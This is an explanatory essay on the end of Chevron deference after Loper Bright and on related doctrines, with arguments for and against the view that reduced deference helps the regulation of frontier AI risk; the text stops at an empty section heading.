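# Whether reduced judicial deference to agencies helps or harms the governance of fast-moving AI risk

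## What judicial deference was and what replaced it

Judicial deference to agencies means that a court accepts a government agency's interpretation of a statute even when the court would have read it differently. The best-known form in the United States, Chevron deference, came from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). It required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The Court ended Chevron deference on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). By then more than 18,000 federal court opinions had cited *Chevron*, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024).

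The change matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because Congress rarely regulates a technology in detail. It usually passes a general statute and leaves an agency to write binding rules under it, so whether a court upholds a rule on AI may depend on how judges read the statute. The stakes are highest for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and for catastrophic risk, which is the risk that misuse of AI, or AI systems acting outside human control, will cause mass casualties or comparable damage.

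### How a federal rule comes about

The dispute that ended Chevron deference concerned a federal rule on herring fishing, made in the usual way. In 1976 Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act to stop overfishing off the American coast. Under the Act, eight regional councils draft fishery management plans, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, an agency of the Commerce Department, turns them into regulations. The agency must first take public comment, for sixty days on a plan and for fifteen to sixty days on its regulations, as Judge William E. Smith explained in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025). In notice-and-comment rulemaking, as lawyers call this process, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comment, and then issues a final rule with its reasons.

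In 2013 the New England council proposed that fishing companies pay for the observers on their boats whenever federal money ran out. The council adopted a version of the idea for herring in 2017, the agency approved it in 2018, and the final rule came out in February 2020. It aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain licensed herring boats. If the agency required an observer and did not supply one, the owner had to hire one. The agency estimated that this could cost up to $710 a day and cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

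Two groups of fishing companies sued, one in Washington, D.C., and one in Rhode Island. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A federal court can set a rule aside under the Act if the agency broke the law in making it. The losing side can go to a court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

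### The three questions a court may face

Suppose Congress let an agency require safety tests for "hazardous software", and the agency ordered tests for every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer who sued could raise three objections. It could argue that a trained model is not "software" under the statute, which is a question of what the law means. It could argue that the models cannot do the harm the agency fears, which is a question of fact. Or it could argue that the agency chose its computing threshold without good reason, which is a question of policy.

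Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act gives courts separate instructions for reviewing an agency's legal interpretations, factual findings and policy choices. The court "shall decide all relevant questions" of law. When an agency has found facts after a formal hearing, the court asks only whether "substantial evidence" supports them. The court sets aside a policy choice that is "arbitrary, capricious" or "an abuse of discretion". Under this last test, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, the agency must have explained its choice and have support for it in its record, but the judge need not agree with the choice. Courts apply the same test to the factual basis of ordinary rules, which agencies make without a formal hearing.

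*Loper Bright* changed how courts review questions of law, but not the other two kinds of question. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* (2024) stresses that courts will still review policy choices under the deferential standard wherever Congress has delegated them. How much deference an agency gets therefore depends largely on which kind of question the judge thinks the dispute raises, and lawyers can often argue for more than one, as in *Chevron* itself.

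### Chevron's two steps

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act for states that had missed the national air quality standards. Anyone who wanted to build or modify a "major stationary source" of pollution in those states now needed a permit with strict conditions. Congress did not settle whether a "source" was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant.

A lot of money depended on what counted as the source of emissions. A steelworks might install a furnace that emits 150 tons a year more than the old one and close another unit that emitted 150 tons. If the source is the furnace, emissions have risen and the owner needs a permit. If the source is the whole plant, treated as if it sat under one large bubble, emissions haven't changed and the owner doesn't need one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the stricter view in August 1980. In 1981 a new administration began a government-wide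 review of regulatory burdens, and by October it had let states adopt the bubble. Environmental groups sued and won in the court of appeals, which held that the bubble did not belong in a programme meant to improve the air.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with six justices taking part and all six agreeing. Justice Stevens described two steps for a court that reviews an agency's reading of its own statute:

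1. The court asks whether Congress has "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it has, both court and agency must follow what Congress decided.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the court asks only whether the agency's reading is a permissible one. It need not be the reading the court would have chosen.

The justices found no decisive answer at the first step. The Act defined a stationary source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation", words that fit one building or an entire plant, and the legislative history did not address the bubble. They found the EPA's reading reasonable at the second step. Congress had wanted economic growth as well as cleaner air, and the agency had argued that the stricter definition discouraged owners from replacing old, dirty equipment.

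Stevens's reasons for leaving such choices to agencies still shape the argument today. The scheme was technical, the agency had studied it closely, and judges "are not experts in the field". Agencies also answer to a president whom voters can remove, while judges have no constituency. Stevens guessed that Congress had left the gap because it wanted the agency to decide, never thought about the matter, or could not agree, but it did not matter to the Court which was true. The EPA's change of mind did not count against it either. Courts could still defer after an agency reversal, in which an agency adopts a reading wholly inconsistent with its earlier one while the statute stays the same, because an agency ought to keep reconsidering its policy.

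Later decisions limited *Chevron* mainly to readings that an agency had adopted through notice-and-comment rulemaking or formal adjudication, and excluded questions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts, bound by the precedent, kept applying it until the Court overruled it.

### The decision in *Loper Bright*

The herring case was a good vehicle for challenging *Chevron* because the statute contained so little about who pays for observers. In the Magnuson-Stevens Act, Congress let fishery plans require observers and named three groups that must bear the cost: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats in the North Pacific. It capped the fees for the last two at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It included no comparable provision for Atlantic herring. Judge Walker, dissenting in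 the Washington appeal, inferred that Congress knew how to make fishermen pay and had chosen not to here. The appeals court for Rhode Island started from the norm that businesses pay their own costs of complying with a valid regulation. Both appeals courts upheld the agency's rule with *Chevron*'s help, the one in Washington after finding that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous".

The U.S. Supreme Court considered only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*, and did not decide whether the herring rule was lawful. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, based the answer on section 706. In that section, Congress told courts to decide "all" relevant questions of law, with no exception for ambiguous statutes. It also included deferential tests for facts and policy but none for law, an omission Roberts took to be deliberate. He also read the history as showing that, before 1946,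 courts had respected the views of executive officials but had not treated themselves as bound by them.

Roberts then rejected the presumption behind *Chevron* that Congress intends the agency to resolve any ambiguity in a statute, since many ambiguities are accidental. When a statute is unclear in a dispute between two private parties, the judge works out what it most likely means, and nobody supposes that Congress left the decision to one of the parties. On this view, statutes have "a single, best meaning" whether or not an agency is involved, and any other reading is impermissible. This leads to independent review, in which the court decides for itself and has no duty to accept the agency's answer.

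The government replied that agencies know the subject, that deference keeps federal law uniform across the country, and that filling gaps is really policymaking, which belongs with elected officials. Roberts answered that judges regularly handle technical statutes, with help from briefs by the agency and others, and he saw little value in a uniform reading that was wrong. The third argument is the most fundamental because it concerns whether an ambiguity raises a question of law or policy. Stevens had treated the meaning of "stationary source" as a policy choice that Congress had left open. Roberts held that resolving an ambiguity is legal interpretation, and that it does not become policymaking just because an agency is involved.

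He also had a practical complaint. After forty years, judges still had no agreed test for when a statute was ambiguous enough to trigger deference, and some found ambiguity far more readily than others. Agencies could also change position repeatedly based on the same unclear words, which left people unable to plan.

The decision has two limits. First, Roberts left earlier rulings in place. Where a court had upheld a specific agency action under *Chevron*, that holding remains precedent under statutory stare decisis, and reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overturn it. Second, the majority relied on an ordinary statute, which Congress can amend, so the Congressional Research Service lists writing *Chevron* into law among Congress's options. Justice Thomas wrote in a concurrence that this kind of deference also violates the Constitution, which would prevent Congress from restoring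 it. The majority did not decide the constitutional question.

### What an agency can still rely on

Courts that review a statute independently may still give weight to an agency's reading of it. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court held that this weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the reading is, whether it is consistent with the agency's other statements, and how persuasive it is generally. Under Skidmore, unlike Chevron, a court can always reject the agency's reading. Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. For AI, these considerations conflict. An agency that applies a decades-old statute to a new kind of model cannot claim a long-standing interpretation, though it may well know more than the court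 about what the model can do.

Agencies get stronger support from delegated discretion. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, a court must respect that choice even though it interprets the statute independently. Roberts described three kinds of statute that delegate discretion.

- **Power to define a term.** Operators of nuclear facilities must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase in its regulations.
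- **Power to fill in details.** Congress sets up a scheme and authorizes the agency to make the rules that complete it.
- **A flexible standard.** Congress uses a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The EPA, for instance, is to regulate certain power plants if it finds that "appropriate and necessary".

In such a case, the court confirms that the delegation exists and is constitutional, determines its outer limits, and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. So the third question above, with its more lenient standard, applies once the court has determined those limits.

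The herring case showed how much room this leaves when it went back to Rhode Island. On 15 July 2025 Smith upheld the same rule a second time, now without *Chevron*. The Act lets fishery plans contain other measures "necessary and appropriate" for conserving the fishery, and Smith read that phrase as a broad grant of discretion. He also relied on a provision for penalizing owners who fail to pay for observers, which would make little sense if owners never had to pay. The companies objected that "necessary and appropriate" cannot mean whatever the government likes. Smith agreed, but he found the limits in the Act's ten national standards for fisheries, another procedural statute and the Constitution, and held that the rule respected them.

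The companies had thus gotten a forty-year-old doctrine overturned but still had to pay for the observers. That ruling came from a single trial judge, however, and may be overturned. The New Civil Liberties Alliance announced an appeal that September in *After Ending Chevron Deference* (2025), and the case was still before the appeals court the following January, when NFIB, a small-business association, filed its brief in *Relentless v. Dept. of Commerce* (2026). If the appeals court reads "necessary and appropriate" more narrowly, similar phrases will give agencies in general less authority.

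### Neighbouring doctrines

Even a broad statutory phrase may not authorize a very large step, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for action of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine is older than *Loper Bright* and for a time served as an exception to *Chevron*. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, in 2022, the Court used it against a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, reasoning that Congress seldom grants extraordinary powers through "modest words" or "vague terms". The same statutory words might therefore give an agency discretion to require a $710 observer but not to create a licensing system for frontier AI.

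Two other decisions from the same summer also affect agencies. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the Court held that the six-year period for challenging a rule starts when the rule first injures the person suing, so a new company can challenge an old rule. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, it held that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial if the agency seeks civil penalties, so the agency cannot impose those penalties through its own judges.

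The retreat from deference may still have exceptions. In October 2026 the Supreme Court was considering whether trial courts must defer to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's interpretation of its guidelines. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that Justice Gorsuch worried a ruling for deference would leave a "pretty big hole" in the recent decisions, though the other justices seemed less troubled.

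### Old statutes and fast-moving AI

In Roberts's opinion, a statute's meaning is fixed on the day Congress enacts it. General wording can still cover technology invented later, but the older the wording, the more room there is to argue about whether it does. The Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1914, and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, dates from 1950. Congress could not have considered whether either would apply to a frontier model. Under *Chevron*, when a statute was silent on such a question, courts tended to accept the agency's answer if it was reasonable. Now the agency has to persuade a court that its answer is the best one, or that Congress left the answer to the agency.

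A rule on frontier AI could be out of date before the courts settle whether it is lawful, because developers release new leading models every few months. The herring rule, which governs an industry that changes slowly, took about seven years to get from proposal to publication, and the litigation over it was nearly six years old in January 2026. Going to the Supreme Court made that lawsuit unusually long, and *Loper Bright* did not cause the slow rulemaking, which came before it.

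There are three main positions on what the end of Chevron deference means for governing fast-moving AI. The first is that it helps, because independent review holds agencies to the powers Congress gave them and stops the law from shifting with each administration, a concern Justice Gorsuch also raises in his concurrence. The second is that it does harm, because it moves decisions from expert and politically accountable officials to judges. This was the main argument of Justice Kagan's dissent, and *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026), from the advocacy group the Center for Progressive Reform, makes the same complaint. The third is that it matters less than how Congress words its statutes. The Center's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026) gives this position some support. In it, Federico Holm and James Goodwin describe an emerging consensus that the end of deference has affected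 case outcomes less than people expected.

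## The case that reduced deference helps

Supporters of independent review make four main arguments, most of which come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*. The decision includes Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion and separate concurrences by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch. The justices wrote about fisheries, veterans' benefits and immigration, so applying their reasoning to AI requires a further inference. The imaginary statute described earlier lets an agency require safety tests for "hazardous software". Suppose the agency reads the statute as also letting it ban the release of any model that fails, although the statute does not mention release.

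### Elected lawmakers should make the large choices

The argument from democratic accountability is that the Constitution leaves large policy choices to Congress, whose members voters can remove, and that whether a company may release a powerful AI model is such a choice. Under Chevron deference, an agency could make that choice by interpreting an unclear statute, even if Congress had never considered the question. On this view, courts should uphold a ban on release only if Congress imposed it or gave the agency the power to impose it.

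Gorsuch added that nobody had voted for Chevron deference either. It rested on a guess that Congress wants courts to defer, which Justice Kagan and a co-author had called a "fictionalized statement of legislative desire" in 2001. Gorsuch thought unelected judges could not put their own theory above Congress's instructions in section 706. Thomas argued that Chevron deference was unconstitutional whether agencies were interpreting the law, which is the courts' power, or making policy that Congress had not settled, which is Congress's power.

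Voters also elect the president, who directs most agencies, and Justice Stevens relied on this in *Chevron*. Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the fishing companies' brief in *Loper Bright*, replies in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that Congress is the most politically accountable branch, so agencies should follow its directives rather than the president's. That ranking is debatable, since voters can judge one president more easily than they can divide blame among 535 legislators. The commentator Sarah Isgur offers a better reason in an essay quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Isgur Situates Loper Bright in Roberts Court Broader Project* (2026). She thinks the Court wants to push Congress towards "a lasting solution to our problems, one that everyone can live with". A ban on release that both chambers had voted for would be harder to undo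 after the next election than one resting on an agency's reading of a statute.

The argument applies less to the largest choices. The major questions doctrine predates *Loper Bright*, so even before 2024 an agency would have needed clear authorization from Congress to license all frontier models. Independent review matters more for smaller questions, such as whether a modified copy of a tested model counts as a new model that needs its own tests.

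### People should be able to know the law in advance

One argument for reduced deference rests on fair notice, the principle that the government should hold people only to rules they could have known before they acted. On this view, people learn those rules from the statute, as a reasonable reader would have understood it when Congress passed it. Under Chevron deference, courts accepted it when agencies reversed their interpretations, so even a careful reader could not be sure of the law. Justice Gorsuch borrowed a comparison with the Roman emperor Caligula, who posted his laws so high and in such small print that ordinary people could not tell what they required.

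Gorsuch's examples are individuals affected by deference to agencies. Thomas Buffington, an Air Force veteran, stopped receiving disability benefits when he returned to active service. Congress had let the Department of Veterans Affairs withhold the benefits while he drew active service pay, but the department had added a rule requiring veterans to file a form to restart them. Buffington did not know about the form, applied late and lost part of the money, and the courts upheld the rule as a permissible reading of the statute. Alfonzo De Niz Robles had relied on a court's interpretation of immigration law to stay in the country with his American wife and four children. The Board of Immigration Appeals invoked *Chevron* to override that interpretation and tried to apply its own to him retroactively. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, heard the case, and his court held that the retroactive application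 violated due process.

An AI developer has a similar problem when it plans a training run, because it must commit money and computing power well before it has a model to release. If the agency can decide afterwards that "hazardous software" covers the new model, or that a power to test includes a power to ban, the developer learns its duties too late to plan for them. The problem is worse if the statute carries criminal penalties. Courts traditionally read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused, a principle called the rule of lenity. Gorsuch objected that *Chevron* had let the government benefit from the lack of clarity instead.

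Independent review does not by itself make the law clear, though. Two competent lawyers may disagree about what "hazardous software" means, and the developer will know the best reading for certain only when a court announces it, perhaps years after training. The developer would learn more from a regulation with a numerical computing threshold than from the statute. The argument is therefore stronger against retroactive rules and agency reversals, which critics of *Chevron* regarded as routine, than against a clear rule that an agency publishes in advance. Gorsuch also accepted that sophisticated companies and their lawyers may be able to keep up with changing rules, while ordinary people suffer most. By that reasoning, the leading AI companies have a weaker complaint than a small startup.

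### An agency should not judge its own power

An old legal principle holds that nobody may be a judge in their own case. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, and it has a stake in any dispute over how far they extend. Under Chevron deference, the agency's own opinion could settle the dispute. Supporters of reduced deference conclude that someone independent should decide. Gorsuch pointed to federal judges' life tenure and protected salaries, which the framers of the Constitution adopted after seeing King George try to control colonial judges. Roberts thought deference was perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned "the scope of an agency's own power". In the AI example, the officials who want to stop a release would, under deference, have the main say on whether they have the power to stop it.

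*Chevron* never made an agency the sole judge of what a statute meant, because the agency's reading still had to pass a two-step test in court. But whether a court defers can decide a case, as it did in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), heard by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Under a National Labor Relations Board rule, the new owner of a business had to bargain with the existing union for up to a year, and nobody could challenge the union in that time, even with proof that most workers no longer wanted it. A hospital in Puerto Rico had evidence of this for all five of its employee groups, and the Board refused to consider it.

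The court deferred to the Board and upheld the rule in early 2024. The Supreme Court sent the case back after *Loper Bright*, and on 21 July 2026 a new panel rejected the rule by two votes to one. Judge Rao wrote that the National Labor Relations Act guarantees majority rule and workers' free choice of union, and that the Board could not add to the one exception Congress had made, for the year after a valid election. The Board had claimed a general authority "to create national labor policy" but cited no provision that granted it. Rao answered that a policy can be reasonable even if Congress has not authorized it. An agency that banned AI releases by citing only a general mission to keep the public safe could expect a similar ruling.

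### Congress gets a reason to legislate

The last argument is a prediction that Congress will make more of the hard choices itself. Legislators can avoid blame for a hard choice by passing a vague statute and leaving the rest to an agency, but only while courts let the agency fill the gaps. Once courts stop, people who want regulation have to get a clear statute passed. Mulvey therefore says that independent review forces representatives "to assume responsibility for legislating". In 2024 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more cautious. It expected Congress to draft more clearly and to delegate interpretive power more explicitly, but to find this difficult where an issue was still developing or the parties disagreed. It also expected agencies to become less willing to stretch old, ambiguous statutes to new problems such as AI.

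Supporters of reduced deference hope Congress will pass an AI statute that decides whether developers need permission to release a model and on what grounds an agency may refuse. But reduced deference also gives some legislators a reason not to act. Under *Chevron*, opponents of regulation had a reason to negotiate, because an agency might otherwise regulate without them. Now they can block new legislation and hope that courts will read the old statutes narrowly. The prediction that reduced deference will lead Congress to legislate therefore needs checking against what Congress has passed.

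### Whether the power goes to Congress or to judges

Critics reply that agencies lose power without Congress gaining it. A commentator quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024) warns that the Court "winds up centralizing power in itself", including over "a lot of policy calls". The Cato Institute likewise described a shift of power from the executive to the judiciary. Gluck's *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2024) adds that the Court presented itself in *Loper Bright* as a faithful partner of Congress, but that much of its work on statutes does not fit that description.

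Roberts answered that resolving an ambiguity is not policymaking, and that Congress can revise the statute if it dislikes the result. That answer is incomplete when careful readers find different meanings, as they did in the union case. Judge Randolph dissented, reading the Act as entrusting national labour policy to the Board. He cited Supreme Court decisions from 1987, 1990 and 1998 that had recognized the Board's discretion without relying on *Chevron*. Rao thought the same decisions required the Board's rules to be consistent with the Act. Other appeals courts are divided too. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Hospital Menonita and the Future of NLRB Deference* (2026), four of them also insist on independent judgment about the Board's authority, while the Third Circuit still treats deference to the Board as separate from *Chevron* deference.

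In the short run, judges gain the power to decide what old statutes mean for AI, while Congress gains power only if it responds. Defenders of reduced deference can fairly argue that somebody has to settle these disputes, and that a judge with no programme to run is a better choice than the agency. That argument supports giving the decision to independent judges, but until Congress legislates, reduced deference does little to give it to elected lawmakers.

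### Whether Congress chose to leave the gap

Chevron's defenders deny that agencies were taking anything from Congress, because they presume Congress wanted agencies to resolve the ambiguities it left in statutes. The Supreme Court adopted this theory in 1996. Roberts thought many ambiguities were accidental, and he quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 1989 that an ambiguity "is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power". Roberts also relied on a presumption, that Congress expects courts to interpret statutes in the ordinary way. Neither presumption rests on evidence of what legislators intended in a particular statute, but the text of section 706 supports his.

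His view is partly convincing for old statutes, since nobody in 1914 or 1950 meant to leave a gap for frontier models. But legislators may have chosen broad words to cover things they could not foresee, and the best reading may then be that the agency has discretion. *Loper Bright's Disingenuity* (2025) builds a wider objection on this point. According to the article, *Chevron* already rested on delegation by Congress, the new approach would have produced the same outcome on *Chevron*'s facts, and the Court has changed its vocabulary more than its analysis.

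Mulvey answers that defining a delegation and enforcing its limits requires a court to study the statute more closely than applying *Chevron* did. He concedes that determined judges could use the idea of delegation to bring back something like *Chevron* deference. To the extent that they do, agencies will keep more of their power over AI, and the end of *Chevron* will bring fewer of the benefits its supporters claim.

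### Broad delegation after *Consumers' Research*

A year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court (2025) confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that Congress may still leave agencies a great deal of discretion. The case concerned a fund that helps make communications services affordable, including for rural and low-income customers. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much they pay, with no numerical cap.

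The challengers relied on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its legislative power. A statute satisfies the doctrine if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and nearly all statutes do. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Kagan, writing for six justices, found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, partly by telling it to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programmes, as SCOTUSblog reported.

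Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the majority in both *Loper Bright* and *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Kavanaugh argued in a concurrence that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had "substantially mitigated" many concerns about broad delegation, because the executive must stay within the limits Congress wrote, as discussed in Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025). Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* says that Kagan also relied on *Loper Bright* to read the FCC's powers more narrowly than the dissenters did, which made the delegation easier to defend.

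The objection from this case is therefore partly right. As the Court's majority understands accountability, legislators may leave large choices to an agency if they do so in the statute and give enough guidance. For example, Congress could let an agency block the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and officials would then decide about each model. Under *Loper Bright*, however, the agency cannot infer this power merely from unclear words.

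The majority, Kavanaugh and the dissenters all agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, so it would have to give more for AI than for a minor matter. Gorsuch, who dissented with Thomas and Justice Alito, contrasted the design of a tax stamp with the regulation of an entire industry. Kavanaugh also suggested that broad delegations to agencies independent of the president raise greater concerns, which would matter for an independent AI commission. A critic published by the Cato Institute still thinks the test is so lax that legislators can "shirk the responsibility upon which democracy depends", but only three justices were willing to tighten it.

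### Judge Randolph's criticism of the Court's analysis

In a footnote to his dissent in the union case, Randolph wrote that there was "an error in the Supreme Court's analysis" in *Loper Bright*. Roberts and Gorsuch had faulted the *Chevron* decision for ignoring section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Randolph objected that section 706 did not govern the pollution rule in *Chevron*, because the Clean Air Act has its own judicial review provisions, which displace section 706 for the actions the Act lists. In his view, courts erred later, when they applied *Chevron*'s formula to cases that section 706 did govern.

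Four days after the decision, the law professor Jonathan Adler examined this claim in a Reason article, *Is There Actually an Error in the Supreme Court's Analysis in Loper Bright?* (2026). He cited research by another law professor, John Duffy, who found that the Clean Air Act at the time displaced section 706 for fourteen categories of agency action, and that the rule at issue in *Chevron* fell into none of them. The Environmental Protection Agency had said the same when it issued the rule in October 1981. On this evidence, Randolph appears to be wrong about the history. Adler added that the answer matters little, because courts went on to use *Chevron* deference in cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Randolph accepts, so the Supreme Court had to ask whether it was compatible with that Act.

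Vecchione (2026) argues in *The Hospital Menonita Dissent Demonstrates Why Loper Bright Must be Constitutionalized* that, whoever is right, courts may go back to deferring wherever Congress has exempted an agency's actions from the ordinary statute on which independent review now rests. Vecchione, the lead lawyer for the fishing companies in the Rhode Island case, wants the Court to base independent review on the Constitution instead, as Gorsuch and Thomas proposed.

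Congress could write such an exemption into a new AI statute. The Cato Institute described two general bills that members have already proposed, one from conservative Republicans that would require independent review and one from progressive Democrats that would restore Chevron deference. If Vecchione's view prevailed, a constitutional rule would prevent Congress from choosing deference even if it concluded that an AI agency needed it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from democratic accountability, because it would take the choice away from elected lawmakers. Gorsuch himself wrote that "it is Congress's view of 'good government,' not ours, that controls".

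## The case that reduced deference harms

Justice Kagan agreed with Justice Gorsuch that Congress's wishes should settle who interprets an unclear statute, but she drew the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress knows that its statutes will have gaps and would usually rather have an agency fill them than a court. She was already using AI as her example in January 2024, at the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2024), which the Court decided together with *Loper Bright*. She asked the Rhode Island companies' lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill and put an agency in charge of it.

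### Gaps that Congress cannot foresee

The bill Kagan imagined already had "all kinds of delegations" to the agency. She assumed that questions it did not cover would still come up, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI. Martinez answered that Congress wants courts to find the best reading, as they do with any other statute. But Kagan was asking about cases where judges have tried every ordinary method of interpretation and still have no answer.

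Justice Kagan added in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision that some questions come up decades after a statute passes and could not have been anticipated when it was written. Chief Justice Roberts objected that many gaps are accidental, but this did not change her view. She argued that Congress knows nearly everything it writes will have gaps, so the law needs a default rule, and the best default is the one Congress would generally choose. Congress can always write a different instruction into a statute, but Kagan knew of only two statutes in which it had done so, out of hundreds that it passed or renewed in forty years.

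Congress's silence is weak evidence of what it wanted, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. But Kagan could also point out that the drafters of those statutes could rely on Chevron deference, which the Court had not yet overturned, so they had less reason to spell out an agency's powers than drafters have now.

Statutes that predate a technology have the most gaps. Before the decision, Bullock (2024) gave the example of the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase from 1938, in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He expected more challenges to succeed when agencies apply such words to AI. He illustrated the effect of deference with a dispute over energy standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers said motors of one to three horsepower were too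 powerful to count as small. The court found the statute unclear and upheld the Department of Energy's reading as reasonable. Without deference, the judges would have had to decide for themselves whether the best reading of "small" included those motors.

### Questions that turn on technical knowledge

Kagan argued that legal training is little help in filling many of these gaps. The Food and Drug Administration regulates biological products, including any "protein", so somebody has to decide when a chain of amino acids qualifies as one. She doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding that, whereas the agency has scientists who can work it out together. Similarly, she argued that to decide whether one population of squirrels is "distinct" from another, it helps to know about species and to have applied the same word to other animals.

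Roberts had written that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving statutory ambiguities, and that courts do. Kagan called that idea "malarkey" when applied to questions like these. They were partly talking about different skills, since Roberts meant skill in reading legal texts and Kagan meant the knowledge needed when that skill gives no answer. Their main disagreement is over whether such cases exist, because Roberts held that careful reading always produces a best answer.

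Quinn (2024) described an AI version of the problem in *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank. She discussed the ENFORCE Act, a seven-page bill that would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict exports of AI systems as well as the chips they run on. She asked whether a judge could tell if a drone was an "artificial intelligence system" when it used a language model only to relay information to its operator. She then imagined a drone that ran on conventional code but did everything an AI-controlled drone could do.

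At oral argument, Justice Barrett suggested that the court might define the statutory term and the agency might decide which category a particular product falls into. Martinez largely agreed, as long as courts kept authority over the legal part. Under that division, an agency could examine the first drone and report how much its language model does. The second drone is harder, because deciding whether its code counts as AI means deciding what the term covers. Kagan raised the same objection in her dissent, arguing that interpreters often work out what a word means by applying it to particular cases. She said she would be glad if the majority let courts defer when law and facts are entwined, but she suspected it did not intend to.

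### Agencies that expect to lose

Reduced deference may also affect rules that never reach a court. Cary Coglianese, an administrative law professor, said in FedScoop's July 2024 article *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* that agency lawyers estimate the chance of losing a lawsuit over a rule before the agency proposes it. Coglianese expected them to advise "a more cautious approach", and agencies to propose less ambitious rules as a result.

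Suppose the agency in charge of "hazardous software" wants its testing rule to cover models that another company has modified after release. Under *Chevron*, its lawyers had to be confident that a court would find this reading reasonable, but now they have to predict whether a court will find it the best one. If they are unsure, the agency may leave modified models out or wait for Congress, even if a court would have upheld its reading. Bullock predicted "fewer and less aggressive regulations" both because of this caution and because agencies would lose in court.

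This argument is hard to test. Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told FedScoop that agencies might scale back some of their plans under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI without anyone outside knowing. Agencies could even keep winning the same share of their cases because they attempt less. Supporters of independent review would count some of this caution as a gain, since a lawyer who stops an unlawful rule prevents a lawsuit. The loss comes when agencies drop lawful and useful rules because they cannot predict what a court will decide.

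National rules may also become less uniform. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy group, pointed out in the same article that federal courts may interpret the same statute differently. A developer could then face conflicting requirements in different parts of the country until a higher court resolved the disagreement.

### Who should make the policy choice

Some statutory gaps leave a choice between competing goals. Congress once ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park, and officials had to decide how much aircraft noise that allowed, over how much of the park and for how many hours a day. Kagan regarded this as a trade-off that judges have no mandate to make, and like Justice Stevens in *Chevron*, she would leave it to officials who answer to an elected president. Deciding how much delay to impose on AI developers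 for a given reduction in risk involves a similar choice.

At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing, Justice Jackson argued that whether boat owners should pay for observers was a policy question Congress could have answered either way. She feared that without *Chevron*, courts would start making such policy by majority vote. Martinez replied that a court decides whether Congress required owners to pay or let the agency make them, not who should pay. That distinction is real when the statute contains an answer, but when it doesn't, a judge who has to choose may find it hard to keep personal views of good policy out of the decision.

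However, accountability through the president does not always lead to stricter rules. In *Chevron* itself, the Supreme Court upheld a looser reading that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted under a new administration. Ellen Goodman, a law professor interviewed by FedScoop, noted that much of the reaction to *Loper Bright* was based on the assumption of conservative judges and an executive in favour of regulation, and that the executive could easily change. Deference would equally protect officials who read a statute as requiring little of AI companies. The accountability argument is therefore about who should decide, and deference may not produce the strict rules for frontier AI that some people want.

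### Why AI may be harder than fisheries or air pollution

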